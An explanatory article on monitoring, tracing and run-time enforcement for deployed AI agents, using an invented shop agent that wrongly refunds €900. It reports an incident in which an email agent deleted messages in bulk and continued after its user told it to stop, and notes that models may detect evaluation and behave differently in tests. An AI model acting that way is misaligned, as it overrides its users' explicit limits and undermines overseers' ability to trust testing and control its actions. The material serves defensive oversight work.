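# Monitoring deployed AI models and enforcing rules on them at run time

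## What runtime monitoring and inline enforcement are

Runtime monitoring means recording and measuring what an AI system does while people are using it. Inline enforcement puts an automatic check in the path of a request and holds the request until the check returns a decision. Both matter most for agents, which are language models that call tools (search, payments, email, code) in a loop to complete a task, because an agent's mistakes can move money or delete files, not just produce bad text. Whoever runs an agent therefore has to record its actions, judge whether it still works, trace bad results to their causes and stop forbidden actions before they take effect.

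### An invented example: the €900 refund

In this invented example, an online shop runs a support agent with four tools: look_up_order finds a customer's purchase, search_policy searches the shop's policy documents, issue_refund pays money back and send_email writes to the customer. Under the shop's current refund policy, version 9, refunds above €200 need a person's approval.

A customer asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order and searches the policy, but the search returns the superseded version 7, which allows refunds of up to €1,000. The agent refunds €900 without anyone's approval and emails the customer to confirm, and every call returns "success".

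Ordinary software monitoring would not detect this error, because no server crashed and no tool timed out. The refund is wrong only when compared with version 9, which appears nowhere in the run.

### The path of a request

The customer's message first reaches the application, the shop's own program around the model. The application joins the message to its standing instructions, the conversation so far and a description of each tool, and sends all of it to the model, which often runs on another company's servers. The model replies with either an answer or a request for a tool. A request has a fixed format that gives the tool's name and its arguments, such as issue_refund with an order number and the amount 900. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developer guide to the Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". The application reads the request, runs the operation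 and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with an answer.

So the €900 briefly exists only as text. Code that runs at that point can compare the amount with the cap and block the payment if it is too high. Once the payment provider has the instruction, the shop can record the payment or try to get the money back, but it can no longer prevent the payment.

With some tools, the application has no chance to block a call before it runs. Anthropic runs web searches and certain code on its own servers, and it usually reports these operations to the application only after they have finished. To prevent one, a shop has to leave the tool switched off or rely on Anthropic's controls.

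Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open format for rules on agents, defines eight points at which a policy can allow, warn, deny or escalate: startup, user input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, final output and shutdown. The application can keep a record at all eight, but what it can still stop varies a good deal between them, as the refund run shows for five of the points.

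| Point | What passes there | What a check could still do |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The customer's request for a refund | Reject an abusive or manipulative message |
| Before a model call | Instructions, conversation and, after the search, the text of version 7 | Remove the superseded policy |
| Before a tool call | A request to refund €900 | Deny it, or hold it for approval |
| After a tool call | The search result; later, "success" from the payment system | Withhold version 7 from the model; for the payment, only record it |
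| Final output | The agent's closing message to the customer | Change or withhold the message, with the money already gone |

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) stresses that a control can check only the actions that pass through the point where it sits. The gaps can be easy to overlook. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform describes a model deployment that screens input and output for violent content, and an agent built on that model with its own, weaker checks. The agent's settings fully override the model's, and they leave tool calls and their results unscanned. In the shop, a filter on what customers type and read would have let the €900 refund through, because the customer's request and the agent's reply were both polite.

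### Monitoring, observability, guardrails and governance

People use these words loosely. Ewaschuk (2016) notes in *Monitoring distributed systems*, a guide to how Google's site reliability engineers work, that usage varies even within Google. He defines monitoring as collecting, processing and displaying live figures about a system, such as the number and types of queries it receives.

Observability is the ability to tell from recorded data what a system did and why, so it depends on what the developers chose to record. According to the *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for instrumenting software, developers have instrumented an application properly when they can investigate a problem without adding more instrumentation. The usual record for an agent is a trace, a tree of timed entries called spans, one for each step of a run. If the shop's trace holds only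 the names of the tools and the word "success", the shop can see that a refund went out but not why. Recording the document's version number in the span for search_policy may be enough to explain the refund.

A guardrail is an automatic check that can block, change or escalate an input, an output or an action. It is inline if the request must wait for the result of the check. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of agents' tool calls, shows that the technical step from monitoring to enforcement can be small. Its experiments apply one set of written rules in two modes. In "observe" mode, the software logs each violation and never intervenes. In "enforce" mode, it blocks the forbidden call and returns a denial to the model. If the shop had written its €200 cap as such a rule, observe mode would have logged the violation but let the €900 payment through, and enforce mode would have blocked the payment.

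Monitoring and inline enforcement differ more in their operational consequences than in their code. A false alarm from a monitor wastes a reviewer's time, but the same mistake in an inline check turns away a customer with a valid claim. Even a correct inline check adds a delay. A middle course is to pause a run before side effects such as cancellations so that a person or a policy can approve or reject them, as OpenAI recommends in its documentation for agent developers. The approval that version 9 requires above €200 would be such a pause.

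An instruction in the prompt is weaker than any of these. Microsoft's engineers call such instructions useful but unenforceable, because the model receives them in the same stream as user messages, retrieved documents and tool results, some of which an attacker may have written. Instructions can also fail without an attacker, as in the refund case, where an obsolete policy entered the stream and the model followed it.

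Governance means deciding what a system may do, who may change or waive those limits, and who answers for the result. Someone at the shop chose the €200 figure, and someone should have made sure that the search tool could not reach version 7. A trace can help show that nobody did, but the shop has to decide whose job it was.

### Why tests before release do not replace either

Developers commonly test a system before they release it, and a good test would catch many faults with fewer resources than a monitor. A test can still miss faults, because the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, with release dates from early 2024 to mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. Where the provider allowed it, they set the "temperature" to zero, which removes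 the deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words, but outcomes still varied. For each task they took the share of successful runs, *p*, and scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04. By this measure, consistency remained low across all the models.

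Because of such variation, a short test can miss failures. Suppose an agent mishandles one refund request in fifty, at random. It will pass a five-run test without a failure about nine times in ten (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). If it handles 1,000 requests a day, it will mishandle about twenty of them.

Real users also phrase things in ways that testers did not think of. Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions for each task without changing the meaning, and the effect on success varied widely between models. Most models performed well even when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of their data. A user who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" could still get a different result, though the latest models showed modest improvement.

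One of the two benchmarks simulates customer service, where the most common violation across all models was an incorrect charge or refund. The evidence is limited because the researchers used only 26 tasks, after excluding others for errors in the benchmark, and relied on a language model to judge the results. The newest models also broke the rules much less often than older ones. Still, the finding gives some reason to think that mishaps like the shop's are ordinary.

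The components around the model also change. Companies migrate databases and revise policies, and suppliers change the format of their data or update their tools. A test that the shop ran under version 7 of its policy would have correctly passed a €900 refund. A year later, the same behavior could be wrong because the rule had changed and the model was still using its copy of the old one.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) adds a more worrying reason. Researchers have found models that can detect when someone is evaluating them, so those models may behave differently in tests than in use.

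### From server dashboards to agent controls

The practice grew out of the monitoring of ordinary software. Rao and colleagues recount that by 2008 developers were converging on DevOps, which joins building software to running it and automates checks throughout. MLOps later extended this to predictive models, such as those that score loans or flag fraud. Such a model can run without error messages even as conditions come to differ from the data it learned from, so its operators have to watch for drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or accuracy. Language models brought tracing tools such as AgentOps, which record calls and errors, and guardrails such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails (2023), which check a model's output as it appears. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) treats these two kinds of tools as separate layers. With agents, attention has shifted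 from the text models produce to the actions they take. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that tools for acting directly, by editing files, running code or making payments, grew from 27% of the tools agents use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. A commercial market has followed. Saha et al. (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, describe venture-funded platforms that find a company's agents, record their tool calls and intervene when something looks abnormal. Some customers use these platforms across thousands of agents.

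### NIST AI 800-4 and the state of the field

The survey by Rao and colleagues is the broadest on the subject so far. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as AI 800-4. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for experts from federal agencies (33 attendees), one for outside experts (26) and one for NIST's AI Consortium (157). Those figures add up to 216, although the survey also includes a total of over 250. The staff reviewed 87 papers as well. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the staff sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. This produced six categories of monitoring, each with a guiding question. The last column of the table below applies them to the shop.

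| Category | Guiding question | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Does the agent apply the policy now in force? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Do the four tools respond, and how fast? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and of high quality? | Do customers understand what the agent did? |
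| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Can a crafted message extract a refund? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Did someone approve each refund above €200? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do errors fall more heavily on some groups of customers? |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, but they help explain how the €900 could go undetected. The run passes every operational check but fails on functionality and compliance. A company whose dashboards were built for ordinary software will tend to cover the operational category well and may have little in the other two.

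Their main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology are still "nascent". One workshop participant complained, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Two of the barriers they list apply directly to the shop. The first is fragmented logging. The order database, the document search, the payment provider and the mail system may each keep a separate log, and somebody has to join all four to reconstruct what happened with one refund. The second is missing ground truth, meaning a reliable record of what the right answer would have been. Nobody labels refunds as correct or incorrect when they go out, and the labels that do arrive are often late or expensive, so the shop could not easily calculate its agent's error rate even with perfect logs.

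This evidence comes from note-takers' records of what invited practitioners said and from papers from before July 2025. It is good evidence of what people in the field find difficult, but it doesn't measure how often monitoring fails in practice. More recent signs point the same way. Srikumar and Nguyen argued in July 2026 that no mature infrastructure yet exists for monitoring agents at the scale at which companies deploy them. They blame the cost of logging every step, data scattered among firms that do not share it, and the workload of the people who must review the alerts.

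They also address the objection that companies should restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them. They answer that restrictions work for failures one can predict, and monitoring is for the rest. The shop could have predicted that its agent might someday refund too much, and a hard cap on issue_refund would have stopped the €900 refund. But the agent would have kept reading version 7, and the cap would have given no one a reason to notice this on refunds under €200.

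## Recording what a deployed system does

The shop needs a record of the document that each search returned to notice that its agent is still reading version 7. A developer has to write code to create that record, and adding this code is called instrumentation. An instrumented program opens a span when a step begins, attaches named facts called attributes to it, and closes it when the step ends. Every span holds its own identifier, the identifier of its trace and the identifier of the span above it. Software can use these identifiers to rebuild the tree later, even when the steps ran on different machines, as long as each machine passes the identifiers along with the request.

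Ready-made libraries automatically open spans for the common model services and agent frameworks, but they don't cover every function a company writes itself. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, application code often runs tools directly, and developers should instrument by hand any tool calls that the automatic libraries miss. The shop probably wrote issue_refund itself, so the trace could easily omit the step that moves the money.

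### The refund run as a tree of spans

The refund run produces eleven spans when fully instrumented. The names below follow OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, and the notes on the right describe what happened.

```
invoke_agent support_agent
├── chat                            model requests look_up_order
├── execute_tool look_up_order      "success"
├── chat                            model requests search_policy
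├── execute_tool search_policy      "success"
│   └── retrieval refund_policies   returns version 7
├── chat                            model requests issue_refund, €900
├── execute_tool issue_refund       "success"
├── chat                            model requests send_email
├── execute_tool send_email         "success"
└── chat                            closing message
```

The tree has four types of span: invoke_agent covers the whole run, chat covers one model call, execute_tool covers one tool call, and retrieval covers one search of a document store. Chat and tool spans alternate as the agent loops.

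### What the conventions require

A semantic convention is an agreed list of names for recorded operations and their attributes. Without one, each library picks its own name for the same fact, and a chart built on one name leaves out data stored under another. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) lists silent failures among the reasons to care about shared names. A dashboard that adds up tokens under the wrong name displays zero without an error message.

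OpenTelemetry classes each attribute as required, conditionally required (usually when the value is available), recommended, or opt-in. Libraries leave out opt-in attributes until a developer asks for them. Few attributes are required outright. All four operations must record the operation's name, and chat and invoke_agent must also record the name of the model's provider. A step that fails must record the type of error. A trace of the refund run could therefore meet every requirement without including the amount or the policy version.

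The next table lists the fields the shop would want. The levels come from the page on model spans and from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

| Field | Span | Level | Use in explaining the €900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model requested | chat | Required when available | The model that the shop chose |
| Model that answered | chat | Recommended | Whether the provider used a different one |
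| Agent version | invoke_agent | Required when available | Which release of the agent ran |
| Prompt version | chat | No field; the full text is opt-in | Whether the instructions mentioned the €200 limit |
| Tool version | execute_tool | No field | Whether search_policy had recently changed |
| Tool arguments | execute_tool | Opt-in | The order number and the amount |
| Tool results | execute_tool | Opt-in | The text that the search returned |
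| Document identifiers | retrieval | Opt-in | Which policy the agent followed |
| User the agent acts for | invoke_agent | No dedicated field | Whose request led to the payment |

The model name in a request can differ from the one in the response even when nothing has gone wrong. In OpenTelemetry's examples, an application requests "gpt-4" and gets a response from "gpt-4-0613". A provider can point the general name "gpt-4" at a newer model, so an operator that records only the requested name may not notice the change.

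OpenTelemetry recommends recording at least an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document, but doesn't mention a version. If the shop stores both policies under the identifier "refund-policy", its trace will look the same whichever one the search returns. To distinguish them, the shop needs to use identifiers such as "refund-policy-v7" or add its own version field.

The missing user field is harder to justify. A developer can learn from the agent's name and version which software ran, but TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out that an auditor wants to know who authorized the agent to act, under what constraints, and whether those constraints held. The shop can add the customer's account number as a custom attribute, and it should probably add the approver whenever version 9 requires one. Developers can easily miss a span when they set these values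 by hand. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry added "context-scoped attributes" to its specification. A developer sets them once, and every span inside the run inherits them. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), a monthly digest from a monitoring company, notes that the language libraries have not yet adopted them.

### Why message content is opt-in

Prompts, customers' messages and model replies are often the most useful evidence about a bad decision, but OpenTelemetry says libraries should not capture them by default. Its reasons are storage costs, legal requirements, and the need to give different people access to operational data and to users' data. For example, an engineer checking why the agent is slow doesn't need to read customers' complaints.

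Developers who want to record the content can put it on the spans or keep it in a separate store. OpenTelemetry considers the first option suitable mainly for testing before release, or for systems with manageable volumes and storage that complies with privacy law. For production it recommends the second, with separate access controls for the store and only a reference to the text on the span. A library can support this with a hook, a function that the developer supplies and the library calls with the messages and the span. The hook uploads the text and writes the reference on the span. OpenTelemetry hasn't yet defined a common format for these references, so each company has to invent its own, and other companies' tools may not be able to follow the references.

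### The status of the conventions

The conventions are still in what OpenTelemetry calls "Development", and their names and levels can change. In June 2026 the project moved them from its main collection into their own repository, where their maintainers can publish without waiting for the main release cycle. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice that replaced the old page, confirms the move but doesn't give the conventions' status. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the new repository still marks them as Development and had no official release as of August 21.

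An older library and a newer one in the same application can therefore use different names even when both follow the rules. OpenTelemetry tells libraries that follow version 1.36 or earlier to keep producing the old names unless the operator sets a switch for the newest experimental ones. Two rival vocabularies, OpenInference and OpenLLMetry, are also in use. In May, Datadog described a new component that translates both into OpenTelemetry's names as the data passes through, so companies can switch without changing their instrumentation. The shop would do well to run one known request after every library upgrade and check that the fields it relies on are still there.

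### Three places to record

A company can record an agent's behavior using a proxy that the agent's requests pass through, a library inside the application, or data that other systems export afterwards.

| Position | What it records | What it misses | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy between application and model | Full requests and replies, including proposed tool calls and the results sent back to the model | Whether a tool really ran; traffic that takes another route | A request to the model, or a reply that proposes a forbidden call |
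| Library inside the application | Every instrumented step, with versions, document identifiers and the customer | Code that nobody instrumented; programs that the agent starts; work on the provider's servers | Nothing by itself, though developers can add a check to the same code |
| Export after the event | Results in other systems, such as completed payments | The reasons for them, and anything the other system discards | Nothing |

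A proxy suits a company with many agents because one installation covers all of them and no team has to change its code. In the refund run, it would have captured the text of version 7 sent to the model and the model's reply with the request to pay €900, and it could have withheld that reply. But every request depends on the proxy, so if it breaks, the shop must either stop the agent or let it run unrecorded. Proxies also complicate the record. OpenTelemetry warns that a span may name the wrong provider, because many companies offer models through an interface that OpenAI designed, and the application may not know which company it is using.

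The library's record explains the refund most fully, since only code inside the application can easily attach the agent's version and the customer's account. The library usually sends its spans to a collector, a separate program that processes them and forwards them to storage. Eom, Groves and colleagues describe in *Datadog Agent Observability natively supports OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* how a company can use the collector to redact, enrich and route data before it leaves the network. The collector can't stop a step, because it receives only a description of it.

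Exports contain little about why something happened, but they don't depend on the agent's developers instrumenting everything. If the payment provider's daily file lists 412 refunds and the shop's traces contain only 409 issue_refund spans, three refunds went out by a route the shop wasn't tracing. The shop can match each of the other refunds to its trace by writing the trace's identifier into the payment's reference field. This also reduces the fragmentation between logs that participants in NIST's workshop complained about.

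The library and the export together are a sensible minimum for an agent that can spend money. A proxy is most useful when a company can't rely on every team to instrument its own code.

### What it costs to keep everything

The refund run is short. A larger service might handle 50,000 runs a day, with 40 spans in each run and 5 kB in each span:

50,000 × 40 × 5 kB = 10,000,000 kB = 10 GB a day

That is 2 million spans a day and about 3.7 TB a year. The 5 kB figure leaves room for attributes and short results but not for long conversations, which can take up much more space because the application resends the whole conversation with every model call. If a run has 15 model calls and each adds 4 kB of new text, the first call contains 4 kB and the last 60 kB. A library that records the input on every chat span stores 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 15) = 480 kB for the run, or 24 GB a day across the service.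 Storing each piece of text once takes 60 kB a run, or 3 GB a day. Compressing the repeated text would narrow the gap, but many monitoring services charge for data as it arrives, before compression.

### Sampling, and the failures it loses

Operators usually handle such volumes by keeping a sample. In the simplest method, software decides at random, at the start of each run, whether to keep all of its spans or none. A 1% sample cuts 10 GB a day to 100 MB. It still contains 500 complete runs a day, which is enough to study common problems, since a fault that affects one run in twenty will appear in about 25 of those runs.

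A 1% sample catches rare faults slowly. If a failure occurs in 1 of 10,000 runs, the service produces 50,000 / 10,000 = 5 failures a day. The sample catches 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 of them a day, or one every 20 days on average. The chance that it catches none of the 100 failures in a 20-day period is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each failure is a €900 refund, the shop will on average have paid out €90,000 by the time it has one example to study.

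Sampling runs more selectively at the start is difficult because little is known then. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that a library should give a sampler when a chat span opens: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. These would all be the same for a €900 refund and a €9 one.

Tail-based sampling waits until a run has ended to decide whether to keep its trace. In a guide by Bill Meyer and Eddie Cai, summarized by Datadog, all the spans of a run go to the same collector, which holds them until the trace is complete. It then keeps runs with errors, unusually slow runs, runs that meet other chosen conditions, and a random share of the rest. The collector calculates request counts, error rates and durations before it discards anything, so those figures still cover all traffic. The guide's example configuration cuts the volume of exported traces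 by about 98%. The same reduction would bring the service's 10 GB a day down to about 200 MB.

The method suits short web requests better than agents, whose runs can stay open for a long time, for example while waiting for a person to approve a refund. If runs last an hour on average, the collector holds about 2,000 unfinished ones at any moment. They take up only about 0.4 GB of memory, but the collector loses this data whenever it restarts, and any change to its configuration currently causes a restart. An accepted proposal would limit restarts to the affected components.

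Its more serious weakness is that the rules can use only what the spans contain. An error has to be recorded as an error, and Honeycomb, another monitoring company, advises developers to pass a failed tool call's error status up to the parent span. The refund run contains no error, so it is sampled at random along with the correct runs. If the collector keeps 1% of those runs, the shop again gets only one example every 20 days.

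The remedy is to write rules that select runs by their consequences. The shop could keep every run that contains an issue_refund span, whatever its status. If 2% of the 50,000 runs issue a refund, this adds 1,000 runs of 200 kB each, or 200 MB a day. The record would then include every wrong refund. A narrower rule, such as keeping refunds above €200, saves more space but works only if the shop has turned on recording of tool arguments. It would also drop the smaller refunds that the agent made under version 7.

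These rules still depend on someone anticipating the consequence. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that she is not entitled to a refund, it makes no payment and raises no error, so only the random sample of runs can catch the mistake. If five such failures happen each day, the shop would have to keep 20% of its runs, or 2 GB a day, to catch one on average. At that volume, some companies may find it simpler to keep everything for a few days and sample only what they archive.

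A company can also store message content separately from spans, which lets it keep every conversation in cheap storage and detailed spans for only a few. OpenTelemetry recommends running the upload hook whether or not the sampler keeps the span. The hook has to save the trace's identifier with the text, because a reference stored on a span is lost when the span is discarded.

### Redacting personal data

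Customers type names, addresses and card numbers into support chats, and the same details come back in order records and emails. OpenTelemetry attaches warnings about sensitive information to messages, tool arguments, tool results and search queries. These fields also best explain a wrong refund, so many companies redact personal data from them before storage, either in the upload hook or in the collector. Redacting in the upload hook is safer because unredacted text never leaves the application.

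Most redaction relies on patterns, such as "sixteen digits in a row" for a card number. Patterns work acceptably on numbers but badly on free text, where a customer may mention a neighbor's name or an illness in any wording. Overlapping patterns can also interfere with each other. In August 2026, Datadog reported a fix to OpenTelemetry's redaction component, which had been applying patterns in an unpredictable order. For example, if a pattern for ten-digit phone numbers runs before one for sixteen-digit card numbers, it masks ten digits of a card number. The card pattern then no longer matches, and the other six digits remain readable. Because the order varied from run to run, the same settings could pass a test and later leave data exposed.

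Redaction also destroys evidence, and how much depends on the method. A pattern that masks every number would remove the €900 from the trace along with the card details. Replacing each customer number with the same word, such as "[CUSTOMER]", hides mix-ups between customers. If the agent looks up the wrong person's order and refunds it, both the request and the order show "[CUSTOMER]", and the run looks correct. If the shop instead replaces each customer number with its own consistent code, the request might come from c_41 and the order belong to c_87, and an engineer can see the mix-up without knowing either name. However, anyone who holds the key can link the codes back to customers, so the shop has to protect the key and may still have to treat the codes as personal data.

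No method lets an engineer recover a redacted detail that later turns out to matter, such as the exact wording that led the agent to misread a request. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text briefly in a store that few people can open, and to keep the redacted spans for longer, subject to any legal duty to retain logs. At 3 GB a day, 30 days of full conversations take up 90 GB. The shop then has a month to discover a bad refund before the customer's exact words are deleted.

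## Tracing a decision back to its inputs and components

The shop can trace the €900 back to what produced it as long as it still has the full text of the refund run. Decision lineage is the recorded chain from an output or action back to the inputs, versions and components behind it. People use "lineage" to mean three different things: what was present when the agent decided, what its output drew on, and what would have changed the output. Only the third is about causes, because version 7 could have been in the model's input without affecting the reply, and a reply can repeat what a document says but still have come out the same without it.

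The answers also differ in reliability. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, sorts the links in a record by how they were established. Software logs some links as the agent runs, such as which document a tool call used. People or models infer others afterwards, including most claims that one step depended on another. Links that the agent declares itself are the least reliable, because a model can cite a passage it did not use.

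### What was present when the agent decided

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), from the body that sets standards for the web, provides a common vocabulary for records of this kind. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a document or a payment. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, and can be a person, an organization or a piece of software. In these terms, the path from the payment to the old policy has six links:

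```
€900 payment         wasGeneratedBy   issue_refund call
issue_refund call    used             request to refund €900
refund request       wasGeneratedBy   third model call
third model call     used             search result
search result        wasGeneratedBy   search_policy call
search_policy call   used             refund policy, version 7
```

Two more links record responsibility. The wasAssociatedWith link connects the issue_refund call to the support agent, and the actedOnBehalfOf link connects the support agent to the shop. Under W3C's definition of delegation, the shop keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

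An entity in PROV needs fixed aspects, so a document that changes over time needs a separate entity for each version. PROV can then record version 9 as a revision of version 7, a link that the run itself did not contain. With this link, the shop can search for every payment that traces back to a policy it had already replaced by the day of the refund, including refunds under €200.

The third model call also used the customer's message, the order record and the standing instructions, so the graph has a path from the payment to each of them too. W3C warns that one thing can derive from another only if such a path exists, but the path doesn't prove that it did. Its example is a painter who mixes a color and never puts it on the canvas. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the vocabulary to AI agents, but a list of everything in a model's input still doesn't show which parts affected the output.

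### What the output drew on

One way to narrow the list is to look for the input that most resembles the output. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LMLineage*, describe a system that does this for each sentence an agent writes. It runs beside the agent on a copy of the session, so it needs neither access to the model's internals nor extra model calls. It relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words or sentences so that similar meanings get similar lists. For each output sentence, the system takes five steps:

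1. It compares every word of the sentence with every word of each input document.
2. In each document, it searches for the stretch of text, or window, that best matches the sentence.
3. It compares the sentence as a whole with each document's best window, which gives a similarity score.
4. It picks the document with the highest score as the main source.
5. It multiplies the confidence attached to that source by the similarity, and assigns whatever is left to the model's own knowledge.

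In one session that Hou and colleagues recorded, a sentence was attributed 72% to the user's message and 28% to the model. The model's share is only the remainder, so if a model heavily reworded a fact it had copied from a document, the similarity would fall and the model's share would rise.

The published formula for the window search multiplies the average word match by the square root of the window's length. Neither factor can fall as a window grows, so the entire document would score highest by the formula alone. Hou and colleagues assume windows about as long as the sentence, so the search presumably limits the length in some other way.

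Researchers tested LMLineage on ten Chinese-language questions, each with web pages and an answer from a language model. They labeled the 71 sentences in those answers by source, with a language model's help. Three other models then answered the same questions. LMLineage identified the right type of source (the user's message, the web or the model itself) for 66% to 79% of these models' sentences, depending on the model. A simpler method, which compares each output sentence with every input sentence, was right for 41% to 57% and took at least 17 times as long. It tended to pick the web wrongly because a web page with thousands of sentences is likely to contain a close match by chance, while a user's message has only two or three sentences.

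These results come from a small test whose labels were based on a different model's answers, which may have added errors. When Hou and colleagues joined the cases into longer sessions, average accuracy fell to between 55% and 63%. The system took about a second per turn in those sessions, but on a live server without a graphics processor it took 8.7 seconds for a typical job and 168 seconds for the largest. The agent doesn't have to wait for the system to finish, so the delay matters little for an investigation.

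The shop's case would probably be harder than the test. If the search had returned both version 7 and version 9, the two might have differed in only a few figures and received almost the same similarity scores. Even a perfect match with version 7 would not show that the shop had replaced it.

### An instruction lost from a mailbox agent's context

Hou and colleagues also use lineage to choose what an agent can safely forget. When a conversation nears the model's length limit, many agents compact it by replacing earlier messages with a summary. As a warning, Hou and colleagues mention a publicly reported incident in which an assistant deleted business emails after compaction removed a "do not delete" instruction. They don't name the incident, but their description closely fits one that Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported in February 2026.

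Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account of connecting OpenClaw, an AI agent running on her own computer, to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked in a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction. It began deleting emails in bulk and continued after she messaged it from her phone to stop, so she had to run to the computer. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. The commands in Yue's screenshot targeted messages older than February 15 that were not on a list to keep.

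Compaction is Yue's explanation, and she wasn't sure it was complete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive. She said she might have missed one and had not yet worked that out. A saved copy of the model's input just before the first deletion would show whether it still contained her instruction. A PROV record could treat compaction as an activity that used the conversation and generated the summary, so an investigator could compare the two. Matching sentences would not help, because a missing instruction leaves no text to match.

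Hou and colleagues propose a more selective form of compaction. Their system shortens a document after two turns in which no output sentence drew on it, and leaves the user's messages intact. In ten artificial sessions that changed topic halfway through, it never shortened the wrong document, but it shortened the outdated one only 30% of the time. In seven of the sessions, it attributed the early answers to the user's question, so it never started tracking the web page. The system might not have helped Yue, because her inbox was very large and it falls back on ordinary compaction when a conversation gets too close to the length limit.

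### What would have changed the output

To find out whether version 7 made a difference, the shop can remove it from the input and see how much less likely the model becomes to request the €900 refund. A language model assigns a probability to each next piece of text, and adding up the logarithms of these gives the log-probability of the whole output. The closer it is to zero, the likelier the output. *ContextCite* (2024) is an early statement of this approach, known as context attribution. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of a source *sᵢ* as

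score(*sᵢ*) = log p(*R* | *Q*, *C*) − log p(*R* | *Q*, *C* without *sᵢ*)

where *R* is the response, *Q* the question and *C* the context, meaning all the sources together. The shop would keep *R* fixed as the request to refund €900. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Model's input | Log-probability | Probability | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −1.2 | 30% | n/a |
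| Without version 7 | −6.0 | 0.25% | 4.8 |
| Without the customer's message | −1.3 | 27% | 0.1 |

Without version 7, the request becomes about 120 times less likely. Removing the customer's message has little effect, even though nobody would have issued a refund if she had not asked for one. This is because the test removes only her message. The order lookup and policy search that followed from it stay in the input, and they already suggest that a refund is under way. Removal therefore measures what a source adds to everything else in the input, and it can understate the importance of the event that started the run.

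The shop may learn more by replacing version 7 of the policy with version 9 than by deleting the policy. If the €900 request then becomes very unlikely, the outdated document explains the error. If the request stays likely, the agent would probably have ignored the €200 limit anyway, and fixing the search would not be enough.

Removing sources one at a time can take a lot of computation, since a context with 40 sources needs 41 passes through the model. Liu and colleagues reduced the computation by reusing earlier calculations, removing whole groups of sources before single ones, and substituting a smaller model from the same family. Together these changes made the calculation up to 300 times faster, with results close to the full method's. Both the full method and the faster versions require log-probabilities for a fixed output, which a company that rents its model may not be able to get.

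#### When two sources state the same fact

Suppose a help page in the search results also said that the agent could refund up to €1,000. Removing either version 7 or the help page alone might lower the log-probability only from −1.2 to −1.3, because the other source still supports the refund. Each source would then appear irrelevant, even though removing both lowers the log-probability to −6.0.

Real documents often state the same fact in more than one place. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. In a test sample from one benchmark, about one question in five depended on a fact that also appeared outside the passage marked as its source. The researchers then tested questions that had such a copy and that a model had answered correctly. Across four models, 41% to 56% of these answers stayed correct when the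 researchers hid the marked passage but failed when they also hid every other known copy. Each model's figure rests on only 25 to 32 questions, and a language model did the original labeling, though two people checked a sample of it.

The shop can handle duplicates by finding every document that states the €1,000 limit and removing them all at once. Yuan and colleagues did this with copies that software had found, and closed 78% of the gap between hiding one passage and hiding all of them. This method tests whether the output depends on the fact, but it can't show which copy the model used.

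Shapley values, a method from game theory, instead divide the credit among the sources. They average a source's effect over every possible order of adding the sources. If version 7 comes first, it raises the log-probability from −6.0 to −1.3, a gain of 4.7. If it comes after the help page, the gain is only 0.1. The average is 2.4, and the help page gets the same, so the two add up to the full 4.8. The calculation needs the log-probability for every combination of sources, which means four combinations for two sources and over a million for 20. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calls the exact calculation feasible only for a small number of documents. It also notes that the method assumes independent documents, which is unrealistic for documents that answer the same query.

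#### Removal in longer runs

Agents' runs are harder to analyze than single answers because a cause can lie several steps back. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied removal to 1,349 runs in which annotators had marked one main cause for an action or refusal. The method ranked that cause first in 54% of them. For unsafe actions, it succeeded 85% of the time when the cause came immediately before the action but only 37% when other steps came between. Language models helped mark the causes and people reviewed them, so these figures measure agreement with the annotators' judgments.

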